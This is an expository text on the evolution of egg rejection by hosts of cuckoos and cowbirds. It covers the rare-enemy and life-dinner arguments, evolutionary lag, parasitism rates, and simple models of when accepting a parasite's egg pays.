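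With one predator for every 100 prey, the same improvement lengthens a prey animal's life by 2%, and selection is now stronger on the prey. Selection is equally strong on both at one predator for every 250 prey. A single chase is the same in all these cases, with the prey animal risking its life and the predator a meal.

Rarity outweighs the life-dinner principle more easily when:

- prey greatly outnumber predators
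- prey often die of other causes
- predators seldom die of other causes
- predators make few kills, or starve easily when they fail.

If prey died only from predation and predators died only from starvation, selection on the two would be equally strong, whatever their numbers. Even if predators were rare, every prey animal would eventually die from predation.

McLean and colleagues also modelled a race in which both species evolve running speed and the faster animal wins each encounter. When prey greatly outnumbered predators, the predators ended up faster, and in some cases nearly every attack succeeded. The opposite extreme, in which nearly every attack failed, never occurred. Predators that almost always fail are under strong selection to improve, but prey that almost always lose may not be if few are ever attacked.

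Selection on both foxes and rabbits also weakened when their speeds were far apart, because a slightly faster rabbit gains very little if every fox can still outrun it. Similarly, a host whose parasite lays almost perfect copies of its eggs might gain little from slightly sharper discrimination, because it would detect hardly any more of the parasite's eggs.

### Replacing the predator with a cuckoo

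McLean and colleagues suggest that relative numbers should matter for parasitism as well as for predation, but several of their assumptions don't fit brood parasites. A host survives being fooled by a cuckoo, so lifespan is the wrong measure of its success. A female cuckoo whose egg is rejected loses that offspring but doesn't starve, and her output falls in proportion to the share of eggs that hosts reject. The models also leave out the drawbacks of defence, such as hosts throwing out their own eggs by mistake.

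Counting young instead of years gives a version that suits cuckoos better. Let k now be the share of cuckoo eggs that hosts accept. A cuckoo's output is proportional to k, so a small increase in k has a proportional benefit of 1/k. A host with four eggs keeps 4(1 − p) + 3p(1 − k) of them on average, and its proportional benefit from a small decrease in k is:

selection on hosts = 3p / (4 − p − 3pk)

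When hosts accept every egg, this is the same as the s in the earlier calculation.

British reed warblers have a parasitism rate of 6% and accept 81% of real cuckoo eggs. If hosts accepted a cuckoo's eggs one percentage point more often, that cuckoo would leave about 1.2% more young. A warbler that accepted cuckoo eggs one percentage point less often would leave only about 0.05% more. Selection is therefore about 26 times as strong on the cuckoo as on the warbler.

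Even at a parasitism rate of 50%, selection would be nearly twice as strong on the cuckoo as on the host. It would be stronger on the host only if cuckoos parasitised more than about two thirds of nests. Hosts that reject most cuckoo eggs encounter cuckoo chicks even less often than cuckoo eggs.

Stronger selection on cuckoos doesn't guarantee that they will evolve faster than their hosts. If a female cuckoo lays eight eggs a season, each in a different nest, a 6% parasitism rate means about one female for every 133 host nests. The host population is therefore much larger, so useful mutations should arise in it more often. McLean and colleagues mention population size, generation time and the amount of genetic variation as other factors that can decide which side evolves faster.

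Cowbirds also differ from the model's predators, which are fixed in number and hunt only one kind of prey. Cowbirds use many host species, so their overall success depends little on any one of them. A scarce host may still meet cowbirds often, because more common hosts nearby keep cowbird numbers up.

### How rare are cuckoos in their hosts' nests?

Local parasitism rates for reed warblers can be well above the British average of 6%. At Davies's fenland study sites, cuckoos used 22% of nests in 1985 and 9% in 1986.

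Great reed warblers, which are larger relatives, can face far more parasitism. *Quintuple parasitism of a great reed warbler nest by common cuckoos* gives a rate of 50–60% in its study population, one of the highest ever recorded for the common cuckoo. *Host alarm calls attract the unwanted attention* reports 50–70% at a site in central Hungary and 10–35% for several hosts elsewhere. *Defense behavior of two closely related but geographically distant host species* reports an average of 35.4% for great reed warblers in Slovakia. At that rate, rejection would spread from 1% to 99% in about 27 generations in the haploid model.

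Parasitism rates can also differ greatly between neighbouring habitats. *The role of reed management and habitat quality on brood parasitism* reports that cuckoos parasitised 19.7% of 1,534 monitored great reed warbler nests. The rate was 40% along large canals but between 5% and 17% in the other habitats, and it was higher where cuckoos had more perches. If young warblers often move between these habitats to breed, a gene for rejection will spend some generations in each, so its spread will depend more on the average rate across habitats than on the rate along the canals.

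For most cuckoo hosts, the rate is probably much lower. *Personality of hosts and their brood parasites* gives an average of 1.24% across 72 host species, with a maximum of almost 22%, but doesn't make clear how the average was calculated. At 1.24%, rejection would take roughly a thousand generations to spread in the haploid model, even if rejecters never made a mistake.

Stokke, Ratikainen and colleagues (2018), in *Characteristics determining host suitability for a generalist parasite*, collected 1,871 parasitism rates from populations of 139 songbird species across Europe. They warn that published rates tend to be too high, because researchers prefer to look where they expect to find cuckoo eggs. Rates can also be too low for hosts that are good at rejecting eggs, since they may remove an egg before anyone sees it. If cuckoos laid in 20% of nests and the hosts threw out half of the eggs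 before researchers checked, the recorded rate would be 10%.

Cuckoos may rarely target some of the species recorded as their hosts. Greenfinches and linnets are among the ten hosts with the most cuckoo records in Britain, although both feed their chicks on seeds. Stokke and colleagues think that cuckoos specialising in dunnocks probably laid many of these eggs by mistake, because the three species often nest in similar places. None of 20 cuckoo eggs recorded in linnet nests produced a fledged cuckoo.

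### Are cowbirds a rare enemy?

Cowbirds are often much more common in their hosts' nests. In *Declining Brown-Headed Cowbird (Molothrus ater) Populations Are Associated with Landscape-Specific Reductions*, Cox, Thompson and colleagues (2012) found that cowbirds had used 28% of indigo bunting nests, 22% of northern cardinal nests and 7% of Acadian flycatcher nests in Missouri records from 1991 to 2010. In North Dakota, *Cowbird parasitism in grassland and cropland in the northern Great Plains* (2000) found parasitism rates of 25% in seeded grassland, 34% in natural grassland and 39% in cropland.

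Much of the variation depends on the landscape. Cowbirds need open places to feed, and *Geographic Variation in Cowbird Distribution, Abundance, and Parasitism* (Morrison and Hahn 2002) reports fewer of them in more heavily forested landscapes across North America. For an equal mix of the three species they studied, Cox and colleagues predicted a parasitism rate of 33% where forest covered 23% of the land, and 3% where it covered 94%.

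Parasitism may also be more common in smaller patches of habitat. Davis's *Cowbird parasitism, predation, and host selection in fragmented grassland of southwestern Manitoba* reports cowbird eggs in 69% of the nests examined on a 22-hectare plot, compared with 17% and 20% on two 64-hectare plots. With only three plots, it is hard to know whether size caused the difference.

Some cowbird hosts are rarely parasitized. *Egg rejection behavior does not explain the lack of cowbird parasitism* compiles records for 6,658 red-winged blackbird nests in western North America, 5.5% of which cowbirds had parasitized. *Conventional oil and natural gas infrastructure increases brown-headed cowbird (Molothrus ater)* reports parasitism rates of 3% and 5% for Savannah sparrows in two successive years. Nearly all of those cases were at sites with oil or gas equipment, and the rate at other sites was below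 2%.

Cowbirds usually do less damage than cuckoos, so we can't compare their hosts by parasitism rate alone. Hooded warblers, for example, raise 68% fewer young from a nest with a cowbird. Suppose the egg that the cowbird removes accounts for a quarter of a nest's normal output. Rejecting the cowbird's egg could then save at most 43% of normal output. At a parasitism rate of 25%, a warbler that rejected cowbird eggs and made no mistakes would raise about 13% more young than one that accepted them. A cuckoo host would have the same advantage at a rate of about 15%.

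Parasitism is low among red-winged blackbirds in the west, and Lorenzana and Sealy could not distinguish the loss it causes from zero, so selection for rejection is probably very weak there. Wood thrushes also lose little, so selection on them may be weak even where cowbirds are common.

Rarity therefore plausibly explains why Savannah sparrows, and the many species that cuckoos use only occasionally, accept parasitic eggs. It doesn't explain why acceptance is more common among cowbird hosts than among cuckoo hosts, since hosts generally encounter cowbirds more often. Cox and colleagues note that the three species they studied in Missouri rarely abandon a nest because of a cowbird's egg. Cowbirds parasitize more than a quarter of indigo bunting nests, so parasitism is not rare for that species today.

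Selection acts over many generations, and current rates of parasitism may be a poor guide to past rates. According to Morrison and Hahn, brown-headed cowbirds spread east from the Great Plains in the 1800s and west in the 1900s, although smaller numbers may have lived in parts of both regions before. So some hosts that often meet cowbirds now may have had very few ancestors that did.

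## Do hosts accept because they have not had time to change?

Accepting every egg in the nest worked well for hosts that seldom met a parasite. Their descendants may still do so, even if rejecting the parasite's egg would now be better. Biologists have given two reasons for this evolutionary lag.

Rothstein (1975), in *An Experimental and Teleonomic Investigation of Avian Brood Parasitism*, argued that accepters may lack heritable variation for selection to act on, because a tendency to reject begins with a chance mutation that may not yet have occurred in some species. Davies and Brooke (1989) proposed the other reason, that where few nests receive a parasite's egg, a tendency to reject may already exist but spread so slowly that most birds still accept.

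If hosts lag because the mutation for rejection is missing, no birds should reject, however much harm the parasite does. If they lag because rejection is spreading slowly, some birds should already reject, and their share should be growing.

### How long could a host wait for a mutation?

Suppose one birth in 10 million produces a bird with a workable tendency to reject. If rejection has a 4% advantage, each such mutation has about an 8% chance of escaping early loss. A species with 10 million births per generation would then get a successful mutation about every 12 generations, while a species with 20,000 births would get one about every 6,000.

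The mutation rate is invented, but the example shows how much population size matters. Rothstein thought the Kirtland's warbler might have too few birds to evolve rejection quickly. It numbered about 400 when he wrote, and perhaps 20,000 when cowbirds first reached it. But most of the hosts he studied were abundant. A species with 10 million births would wait 10,000 generations for a workable mutation only if such mutations arose in about one in 8 billion births.

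Rothstein suggested why it could be that rare. A bird either removes an egg or leaves it, so if ejection depends on several genes, a bird with only some of them gains nothing. Selection then can't build up the behaviour one gene at a time. A small bill could make ejection even harder to evolve, because a weak tendency to tug at a strange egg might be enough for a large-billed bird to remove it, but a small-billed bird with the same tendency would fail and gain nothing.

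### Species that cuckoos cannot use

Both forms of lag assume that hosts start out as accepters and that parasites then select for rejection. The hole-nesters and seed-eaters that cuckoos can't use seldom reject odd eggs, which supports this assumption. Davies noted that David Noble found the same among unsuitable hosts in Namibia, so the pattern isn't limited to Europe.

Unsuitable species are also less aggressive than suitable hosts towards a stuffed cuckoo. Reed warblers, which are suitable hosts, attack cuckoos near the nest but keep a safe distance when they mob hawks. They stop attacking cuckoos once their young have left the nest and a cuckoo can no longer harm them. General hostility to large birds would not explain these differences.

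However, seed-eaters may differ from other birds in ways unrelated to cuckoos. Luro and Hauber (2020), in *Avian diet and foraging ecology constrain foreign egg recognition and rejection*, compared diet with egg rejection across 165 species. They estimated a 75% probability that seed-eaters reject less than insect-eaters, and 84% for birds that eat both seeds and insects. They suggest that a short, deep bill may be poor at gripping or piercing an egg, and that seed-eaters may have less sharp eyesight than insect-eaters.

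This weakens the evidence from seed-eaters but doesn't overturn it. The sample contained only 13 strict seed-eaters, and the diets were those of adults, although the chicks' diet is what matters to a cuckoo. Rothstein also cites cases of egg ejection by linnets in Europe and a related finch in Africa, so a seed-eater's bill doesn't make ejection impossible.

Diet can't explain the hole-nesters either. The eastern bluebird of North America nests in cavities, but cowbirds can get in and sometimes parasitise it heavily. In *Eastern Bluebirds Eject Brown-headed Cowbird Eggs* (2006), bluebirds ejected 65% of the 20 cowbird eggs that researchers added to their nests, but none of the 66 eggs from other bluebirds. So hole-nesting birds can evolve rejection where a parasite can reach their nests.

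It seems fairly clear that parasites change their hosts. This makes lag possible, but it doesn't show whether a particular accepter is becoming a rejecter.

### Old and new cowbird hosts

If lag is common, hosts that have lived with a parasite for longer should defend themselves better. Cowbirds provide a natural test because they spread out of the Great Plains after the forests were cleared, probably reaching New York State no more than two or three hundred years ago. In 1965, Harold Mayfield predicted that eastern forest birds would tolerate cowbirds more than grassland birds would.

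Rothstein's first test gave this idea little support. All the rejecters in his experiments, and 20 of the 23 accepters, bred on at least part of the Great Plains. The two species that nest on treeless prairie, the eastern meadowlark and the vesper sparrow, were both accepters. But he had tested only three nests of each prairie species, and only two of all the species he tested usually kept to forest, so he was unlikely to detect a difference between old and new hosts.

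Some long-standing hosts may accept cowbird eggs because the eggs look like their own. Peer, Rivers and colleagues (2017) report in *The Brown-Headed Cowbird* that several grassland birds lay eggs like a cowbird's, and reject different-looking eggs more often than they reject cowbird eggs. These birds have some defence against foreign eggs, but it doesn't work well against the cowbird's.

Hosoi and Rothstein (2000) made a larger comparison in *Nest desertion and cowbird parasitism*. According to Davies, who described the work before its publication, old hosts from grassland and scrub showed stronger rejection than new hosts from the forest, even after Hosoi and Rothstein allowed for how many young each species loses to a cowbird.

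They also found that among the old hosts, the species that lose most to cowbirds reject most, and larger hosts, which lose less, reject less. Among the new hosts, rejection was unrelated to the loss. This pattern is better evidence for lag than the difference in averages, because we would expect it if only the old hosts had had time to adapt to harm from cowbirds.

But the defence Hosoi and Rothstein measured was nest desertion, and biologists disagree about whether birds desert because of cowbirds. Birds also abandon nests after other disturbances. The old hosts live in open country and the new ones in forest, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of a host's history with cowbirds from the effect of its habitat.

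Immigration may also slow the evolution of egg rejection in forest birds, however long they live with cowbirds. Peer and colleagues point out that North America still has large forests without cowbirds, while birds in the small woods of the Midwest lose so many nests to predators that they raise few young. Most of the birds breeding in those woods may therefore come from forests without cowbirds, where rejecting eggs has no use.

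In the previous section's example, a hooded warbler that rejected cowbird eggs raised about 13% more young at a parasitism rate of 25%. With that advantage, rejecters would increase from 1% to 99% of the population in about 75 generations. If only a fifth of all young warblers came from parasitised woods, and the birds mixed freely, the average advantage would be 2.6% and the change would take about 360 generations. If rejecters lost even a few eggs to mistakes in the cowbird-free forests, rejection might never spread while those forests remained, and the hosts' continued acceptance could be mistaken for lag.

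### What separates accepters from rejecters?

Rothstein experimented on 640 nests of 43 species. He made eggs from plaster of Paris, painted them to look like a cowbird's, and usually replaced one of the host's eggs with a fake. He counted a fake as accepted if it stayed undamaged in an active nest for five days.

The species fell into two groups. Among the rejecters, which included the American robin, gray catbird and blue jay, at least 88% of pairs got rid of the egg. Among the accepters, no more than 42% did, and in most species far fewer. Before this work, ornithologists knew of only two North American species that regularly rejected cowbird eggs. A rejecter removes the egg so quickly that an observer seldom sees it.

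The experiments also ruled out some simple explanations. Some accepters may be too small to remove a cowbird egg, so Rothstein gave four species miniature ones that they could easily have removed. The birds accepted 52 of the 60. Most accepters also lay eggs that a person can readily tell from a cowbird's.

The eastern phoebe, a small flycatcher, is perhaps the hardest case to explain. If a cowbird hatches in its nest, the phoebe has almost no chance of raising any of its own young. Its nests are easy to find, and cowbirds often use them. The species can eject eggs, since one phoebe removed an experimental egg much larger than a cowbird's, but phoebes accepted the standard model egg at 47 of 50 nests. Rothstein found no feature that reliably separated accepters from rejecters. He concluded that chance might be responsible, and that phoebes had not yet produced the mutation they needed.

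In *Correlates of Egg Rejection in Hosts of the Brown-headed Cowbird*, Peer and Sealy (2004) tested whether eight features were associated with egg rejection.

| Feature of the host | Why it might favour rejection | Linked to rejection? |
|---|---|---|
| Long contact with cowbirds | More time for rejection to evolve | Yes |
| Large body, and usually a large nest | Cowbirds may have used such hosts more often in the past | Yes |
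| Large bill | Easier to pick up the egg | Yes |
| Close relatives that reject | An ancestor may have passed rejection on | Yes |
| Eggs unlike a cowbird's | Easier to recognise the foreign egg | No |
| Large population | Useful mutations arise more often | No |
| Habit of eating other birds' eggs | The bird already handles eggs | No |
| Thorough removal of debris from the nest | The bird already removes foreign objects | No |

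Peer and Sealy concluded that these results generally support lag. The link with long contact fits lag. The link with relatives suggests that species keep rejection once they have it, which would be less likely if rejecting did them much harm. If rejecting does little harm, it is hard to argue that hosts do better by accepting.

The other links are harder to interpret. Large hosts tend to have large bills, so the link with one feature might be due to the other. A large bill could also make rejection less harmful to the host, in which case small-billed birds might do better to accept.

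The result for population size fits poorly with Rothstein's form of lag. If hosts accept because a rare mutation has not yet arisen, abundant species should tend to get it first. But present-day numbers may be a poor guide, because the relevant number is how many birds met cowbirds over the whole history of the species. Rothstein suspected, for example, that phoebes were scarce before people built structures for them to nest on.

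Peer and Sealy also found that some species accepted cowbird eggs despite having a long history with cowbirds, large nests, large bills, relatives that reject and eggs unlike a cowbird's. Like Rothstein, they suggested that chance might play a role.

The red-winged blackbird has lived with cowbirds for a very long time, yet it accepted the model egg at 89 of Rothstein's 92 nests. Its acceptance is less puzzling than the phoebe's, because it seems to lose so little to cowbirds that even a long history with them may have put little pressure on it to evolve rejection.

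### Cowbird hosts and cuckoo hosts

In Davies's comparison, 27 of 51 cowbird hosts were accepters and 5 were intermediate, while 15 of 58 cuckoo hosts were accepters and 17 were intermediate. The differences in both proportions are larger than chance would readily produce.

Lag can explain the larger share of accepters among the cowbird's hosts if more of them are new. The age of the parasite can't be the whole explanation. Peer and colleagues say that cowbirds have been parasites for about 3 to 4 million years and the common cuckoo's lineage for 6 to 8 million, but rejection needs far less time than either to spread. How recently each host species first met the parasite matters more. The cowbird's spread through North America must have given it many new hosts within a few centuries.

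The shiny cowbird is originally from South America and has only recently spread north into the Caribbean and the south-eastern United States, so its South American hosts should on average have had longer to adapt. Yet Davies found no clear difference in rejection between North and South American hosts, so the comparison doesn't support the idea that hosts accept because they have lacked time to adapt. The samples may have been too small to reveal a difference, or the cowbird may have acquired new hosts in South America too.

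The shortage of intermediate species could be due to cowbirds' higher parasitism rates, as the previous section explained. The shortage also fits Rothstein's form of lag, in which a species has no rejecters until the mutation arises and soon afterwards consists almost entirely of them. *Egg rejection behavior does not explain the lack of cowbird parasitism* notes that cowbird hosts typically either all accept or all reject, whereas the hosts of Old World cuckoos often vary from place to place. But Fugo Takasu's models produce the same split between accepters and rejecters without lag, so the shortage doesn't show which explanation is right.

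A parasite's choice of hosts could also affect the comparison. Luro and Hauber's estimates suggest that, among the birds they matched with cowbirds, current hosts reject less than species that cowbirds don't use. If cowbirds move away from species that throw out cowbird eggs, accepters will make up more of the remaining hosts, even if rejection evolves at the normal rate in every species.

### The dunnock

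The dunnock is the best-known possible case of evolutionary lag in Europe. It keeps the cuckoo's spotted egg among its own plain blue ones. Perhaps cuckoos began laying in dunnock nests so recently that neither bird has adapted to the other.

As long as dunnocks accept every egg, a cuckoo gains nothing by laying one that matches theirs better. This holds whether dunnocks accept because they have not had time to change or because accepting is best for them. The cuckoo egg's poor match is therefore not separate evidence that they have not had time to change, although it is sometimes taken as a sign of it.

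Cuckoos have parasitised dunnocks for at least four centuries. In *King Lear*, written in about 1606, the Fool mentions a hedge-sparrow, an old name for the dunnock, that fed a cuckoo. In the haploid model, at a parasitism rate of 6%, rejecters would increase from 1% to 99% of the population in about 200 generations, or roughly 400 years. If 1% of dunnocks rejected cuckoo eggs in Shakespeare's time, nearly all dunnocks should reject them now.

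Slow spread could still explain acceptance if rejecters were much rarer than 1% at that time, if parasitism was lower, or if rejecting requires two copies of a gene. In the last case, selection would hardly act on rejection while it was rare, because most carriers would have one copy and accept. But the longer cuckoos have used dunnocks, the less likely slow spread becomes. Feeney and colleagues cite estimates that some lines of the common cuckoo have used their hosts for 65,000 to 80,000 years. If cuckoos have used dunnocks for anywhere near that long, a missing mutation would be a more plausible form of lag than slow spread.

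Davies suggested testing the lag explanation with the cuckoos' genes. The female lines that differ least genetically from the others are probably the youngest. If lag is the explanation, these lines should lay the poorest copies of their hosts' eggs and have the hosts that discriminate least. When he wrote, researchers had looked for genetic differences between the lines and found none, so he could not carry out the test.

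Other common cuckoo hosts provide some indirect evidence for evolutionary lag. Across species, Davies and Brooke found no relation between how often a host rejects foreign eggs and how often cuckoos parasitise it, or between rejection and the host's ability to remove eggs. We would expect some relation if every host had evolved its best response. However, published parasitism rates are so unreliable that they could hide one.

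### Magpies that began to reject

The most direct evidence for lag would be a host population changing from acceptance to rejection. In southern Spain, the great spotted cuckoo lays in magpie nests. Soler, Soler and colleagues (1994), in *Micro-evolutionary change in host response to a brood parasite*, recorded how magpies treated its eggs between 1982 and 1992, and put model eggs in their nests. The ejection rate rose by 4.7% a year for models that resembled magpie eggs and by 2.3% a year for models that did not.

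Rejection of real cuckoo eggs rose much more slowly, by only 0.5% a year. This may be partly because magpies remove some of these eggs before anyone records them, so more rejections would be missed as ejection became common. Davies summarised the overall change as a 28% increase in rejection over nine years, while the parasitism rate rose from 40% to 60%.

In Japan, the common cuckoo has recently begun to lay its eggs in the nests of the azure-winged magpie, apparently for the first time. Researchers there reported that the magpies came to reject cuckoo eggs more often within about a decade, as parasitism grew. The timing in both countries is what we would expect from lag.

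But rejection can increase without genetic change. An individual magpie might reject more readily when it sees more cuckoos, much as reed warblers did after seeing a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. Davies noted that reed warblers at his site became less likely to reject as cuckoos declined, too quickly for genetic evolution to be a likely cause. Arnon Lotem and Rothstein raised the same doubt about the magpies.

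The speed of the Spanish change doesn't show whether it was genetic. In the haploid model, at a parasitism rate of 50%, rejecters increase from 40% to 68% of the population in about two generations. That is an upper limit on the speed, because the model assumes that a parasite always destroys the whole brood, whereas magpies can raise some young alongside a great spotted cuckoo. Still, with so much parasitism, genes could contribute to a noticeable change within a decade.

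To separate the two explanations, researchers could test the same marked females in successive years to see whether each became more likely to reject as parasitism rose. They could also move eggs between nests and later test whether daughters behave more like their genetic mothers or their foster mothers. Without such evidence, the magpies show that hosts can respond to a new danger, but we can't conclude that the response evolved.

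If the magpies changed their behaviour without genetic change, they would be a poor example of evolutionary lag. They would already have had a rule that worked when cuckoos became common, and their earlier acceptance may have been the right response to a low risk.

### What would count against lag?

Slow spread is the easier form to test. We can estimate how common rejection should be by now from the parasitism rate, the number of young that rejection would save and the length of contact. If a host has had several times as long as rejection needs to spread and still has no rejecters, slow spread is probably wrong. The whole lag explanation is probably wrong if careful measurements show that rejecters would raise fewer young than accepters.

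A missing mutation is much harder to rule out. *The role of theoretical models explaining the relationships between brood parasites* says Rothstein's explanation assumes that rejection is beneficial and would spread as soon as a mutation for it appeared. If researchers found that some birds in an accepting population reject eggs because of their genes, but had not become more common despite heavy parasitism, that would be strong evidence against his explanation. A few rejections aren't enough to show that rejection is genetic. Rothstein recorded rejection at three of 92 red-winged blackbird nests, but those birds may have damaged an egg or left the nest for another reason.

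Where nobody has looked for heritable variation, almost any acceptance can be attributed to evolutionary lag. A biologist can say that a new host has had too little time to evolve rejection, or that an old host lacks the necessary mutation or had too few ancestors that met the parasite. The phoebe's history allows either explanation. Each may be true, but a biologist who turns to them only after other explanations have failed has not tested them.

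Acceptance can also come at the end of an arms race, after a host has lost its defence. Rothstein classed the common grackle as an accepter because it kept his model egg at 62 of 70 nests. Peer, in *An experimental investigation of egg rejection behavior in the grackles, Quiscalus*, found that two close relatives, the great-tailed and boat-tailed grackles, rejected every model cowbird egg. He concluded that the common grackle once rejected too and had since lost most of the behaviour. Its own eggs vary a great deal, so a grackle that removed odd eggs would probably lose some of its own. Without the tests on its relatives, the common grackle could easily have looked like a species that had not yet evolved a defence.

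Biologists have also applied the idea to chicks. Wasserman, Hersek and colleagues note in *Evolutionary Lag in Cowbird Nestling Recognition by Ovenbirds* that the lag explanation assumes birds can evolve egg recognition. Applying it to chicks requires assuming that birds can evolve chick recognition too. If ovenbirds, which are small forest warblers, could not evolve a reliable way to tell a cowbird chick from their own, more time would not help them.

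It is uncertain whether lag explains why prothonotary warblers accept cowbird eggs. In *Experiments and observations of prothonotary warblers* (2003), Jeffrey Hoover found that the warblers did not desert when he added foreign objects to their nests during laying. He suggested lag, because they lost many young to cowbirds and had probably met them in large numbers only recently. Four years later, he and Scott Robinson reported that nests from which they had removed the cowbird's egg failed more often if cowbirds could get back in, and concluded that cowbirds force the warblers to accept. Peer and colleagues doubt this, partly because it is unclear whether the cowbirds that destroyed the nests were the ones that had laid in them. They still regard lag as the best general explanation for acceptance by cowbird hosts. Choosing between the two explanations for this warbler depends on whether a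 bird that removed the egg would raise more young after any retaliation, which we can't infer from the cowbirds' recent arrival.

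## When does accepting a parasite's egg pay?

Where parasites are rare enough, a host that rejects strange eggs can lose more of its own young by mistake than it saves, so it does better to accept every egg. How rare parasites have to be depends on how many of its own young a host raises by accepting or rejecting, in nests with and without a parasite's egg.

### The reed warbler's payoffs

In 1996, Davies, Brooke and Alex Kacelnik worked out these numbers for reed warblers and cuckoo eggs that closely resemble the warblers' own. Davies reports their figures for an accepter as four eggs in an unparasitised nest and none in a parasitised one, the same as in the haploid model.

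A rejecter picks the wrong egg 30% of the time. In a parasitised nest, this leaves the cuckoo's egg in place, and the warbler raises none of its own young. The other 70% of the time, it removes the cuckoo's egg but cracks half an egg of its own on average, which leaves 2.5 of the three eggs the cuckoo didn't take. It therefore averages 0.7 × 2.5, or 1.75 eggs.

Rejecters can also make mistakes when there is no cuckoo's egg. Davies and his colleagues assumed that this happens in 30% of unparasitised nests, and that the warbler then loses 1.2 eggs. The average for unparasitised rejecters is (0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × 2.8) = 3.64 eggs, which they rounded to 3.6.

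| | Accepter keeps | Rejecter keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No cuckoo's egg in the nest | 4 eggs | 3.6 eggs |
| Cuckoo's egg in the nest | 0 eggs | 1.75 eggs |

Let C be the number of eggs that an unparasitised host loses by rejecting, and B the number that a parasitised host gains. Here C is 0.4 and B is 1.75. If p is the parasitism rate, a rejecter gains B in a share p of its nests and loses C in the rest. The two rules do equally well when pB = (1 − p)C, which gives a threshold of:

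p* = C / (C + B)

For the reed warbler, the threshold is 0.4 / 2.15, or 19% (17% without the rounding to 3.6). Accepting the egg is better for the host than rejecting it only below this threshold.

At the British average parasitism rate of 6%, an accepter keeps 3.76 eggs per nest and a rejecter 3.49. At 22%, the rate at Davies's study sites in 1985, the rejecter keeps slightly more, 3.19 eggs to 3.12. Most British reed warblers probably face rates below the threshold above which rejecting pays, which fits their tendency to accept eggs that match their own.

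In the haploid model, where rejecters made no mistakes, a low parasitism rate only slowed the spread of rejection. When rejecters do make mistakes, they become rarer each generation if the parasitism rate is low enough.

The least certain figure is the error rate in unparasitised nests, which Davies and his colleagues assumed. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* describes how to avoid relying on this assumption by calculating how often unparasitised warblers must make mistakes before accepting becomes the better rule. With Davies's other figures and a parasitism rate of 6%, the threshold is about 9% of nests. Accepting would therefore still be better if the true error rate were half the assumed rate, but not if warblers hardly ever made mistakes in unparasitised nests.

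The result also applies only to eggs that are hard to recognise. If a warbler removed only very odd eggs, and so threw out its own in just one unparasitised nest in a hundred, C would fall to 0.012. If it saved 2.5 eggs whenever it found a cuckoo's egg, the threshold would be about 0.5%, and rejecting would be better than accepting almost anywhere that cuckoos live. So reed warblers can do well by accepting good copies and rejecting poor ones, as many of them do.

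### How different is too different?

A host can reject only eggs that differ from its own by more than a certain amount, called the acceptance threshold. In 1989, the biologist Hudson Reeve proposed that animals should set this threshold at the level that leaves them best off on average. *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* (Ruiz-Raya and Soler, 2020) applies the idea to egg rejection.

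The stricter a host's threshold for accepting an egg, the more of its own eggs it rejects and the fewer of the parasite's it accepts. If the two kinds of egg overlap in appearance, no threshold avoids both errors.

The best threshold is the degree of difference at which keeping the egg and removing it lead to the same average loss. Suppose an egg that different turns up in a share g of parasitised nests and a share h of unparasitised ones. If a correct rejection saves v young and a mistaken one loses m, the host should reject the egg when:

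g / h > (1 − p)m / (pv)

With the reed warbler's figures, m is 1.2 and v is 2.5. At a parasitism rate of 6%, a warbler should remove an egg only if eggs like it are at least 7.5 times as common in parasitised nests as in unparasitised ones. At 22%, they need to be only 1.7 times as common. An egg worth keeping where parasitism is rare can therefore be worth removing where it is more common.

Hosts seem to reject eggs more readily when they have reason to suspect a parasite. Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe an experiment in which great reed warblers usually accepted a fairly good copy of their own eggs but rejected it more often if they had already found an obviously foreign egg in the nest.

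Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023), in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, found a similar effect in American robins. They gave each nest a model egg that looked like either a cowbird's egg or a robin's, and a day later gave it a deep blue one. The robins rejected the blue egg at 18 of the 23 nests given the cowbird-like egg first, and at 9 of the 20 given the robin-like egg first. In their model, hosts also evolved to be stricter about which eggs they accepted when more nests received a parasite's egg.

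Hosts don't always measure difference the way Reeve's model assumes. Several thrushes reject eggs that are browner than their own more readily than eggs that are bluer by the same amount. Great reed warblers and common redstarts use a similar rule. It would work well where parasites' eggs are usually browner than the host's, but a host that used it could miss a parasite's egg that was bluer than its own.

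A host may also keep an egg it has recognised as foreign. Yellow warblers look at the clutch for longer when it contains a cowbird's egg, even if they go on to accept the egg. Ruiz-Raya and Soler list 17 tests in which researchers looked for signs of recognition, such as pecking or touching the egg, separately from rejection. In eight, some hosts appeared to recognise an egg but kept it.

If an accepter already recognises the parasite's egg, the mutation it lacks in Rothstein's account can only be one for removing the egg. But we would also expect a host to recognise the egg and leave it in the nest if removing it were risky or unlikely to benefit the host.

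### When rejection makes parasites scarce

The threshold p* assumes a fixed parasitism rate, but parasites can reproduce only in nests whose owners accept their eggs. As rejecters spread, parasites should become scarcer, which makes rejecting less worthwhile. Fugo Takasu describes his mathematical models of this feedback in *The role of theoretical models explaining the relationships between brood parasites*.

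His simplest model has one parasite and one host, like a line of cuckoos that uses a single host species. Each host inherits a tendency to accept or reject the parasite's eggs. Accepters and rejecters raise the same number of young at a threshold density of parasites.

If every host accepts, parasite density usually rises above the threshold. Any rejecters then leave more young than accepters and spread. Each new rejecter takes a nest away from the parasites, so parasite density falls towards the threshold and rejection spreads more slowly. If nearly every host rejects, parasite density falls below the threshold and accepters increase instead. The population therefore settles at a stable mixture of accepters and rejecters.

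The proportion of rejecters depends on how many hosts there are. Suppose 100 accepting pairs are enough to keep the parasites at their threshold density. Then half the pairs would be accepters in a population of 200, but only a tenth in a population of 1,000. With fewer than 100 pairs, the parasites would never reach the threshold, and every host would go on accepting.

Cuckoo hosts with intermediate rates of rejection could therefore be at equilibrium instead of partway through a change. Takasu argued that most are at equilibrium. In his model, rejection spreads within a few hundred years, because parasites are most numerous when few hosts reject. Davies and Brooke had estimated several thousand years, but they held the parasitism rate constant.

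The model explains the dunnock less well, because dunnocks do not reject parasite eggs. In the model, a host species accepts all parasite eggs only if it is too scarce to support many parasites, but dunnocks are common. Something other than a shortage of nests with accepting hosts might keep cuckoo numbers down, but then Takasu's explanation would not apply.

Takasu's second model has one parasite that uses several host species, as a cowbird does. Each species has its own threshold, the number of parasites above which it benefits from rejecting their eggs. The threshold is low if rejecting does the host little harm or prevents a large loss. For example, three species might have thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 cowbirds in the area. Cowbird numbers might settle at 20, in which case the first species would consist entirely of rejecters, the third entirely of accepters, and only the second of a mixture.

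However many host species there are, at most one ends up with a mixture of accepters and rejecters. This would explain why, within a cowbird host species, nearly all birds accept the egg or nearly all reject it, without invoking evolutionary lag. The species that reject protect the others by keeping cowbirds scarce.

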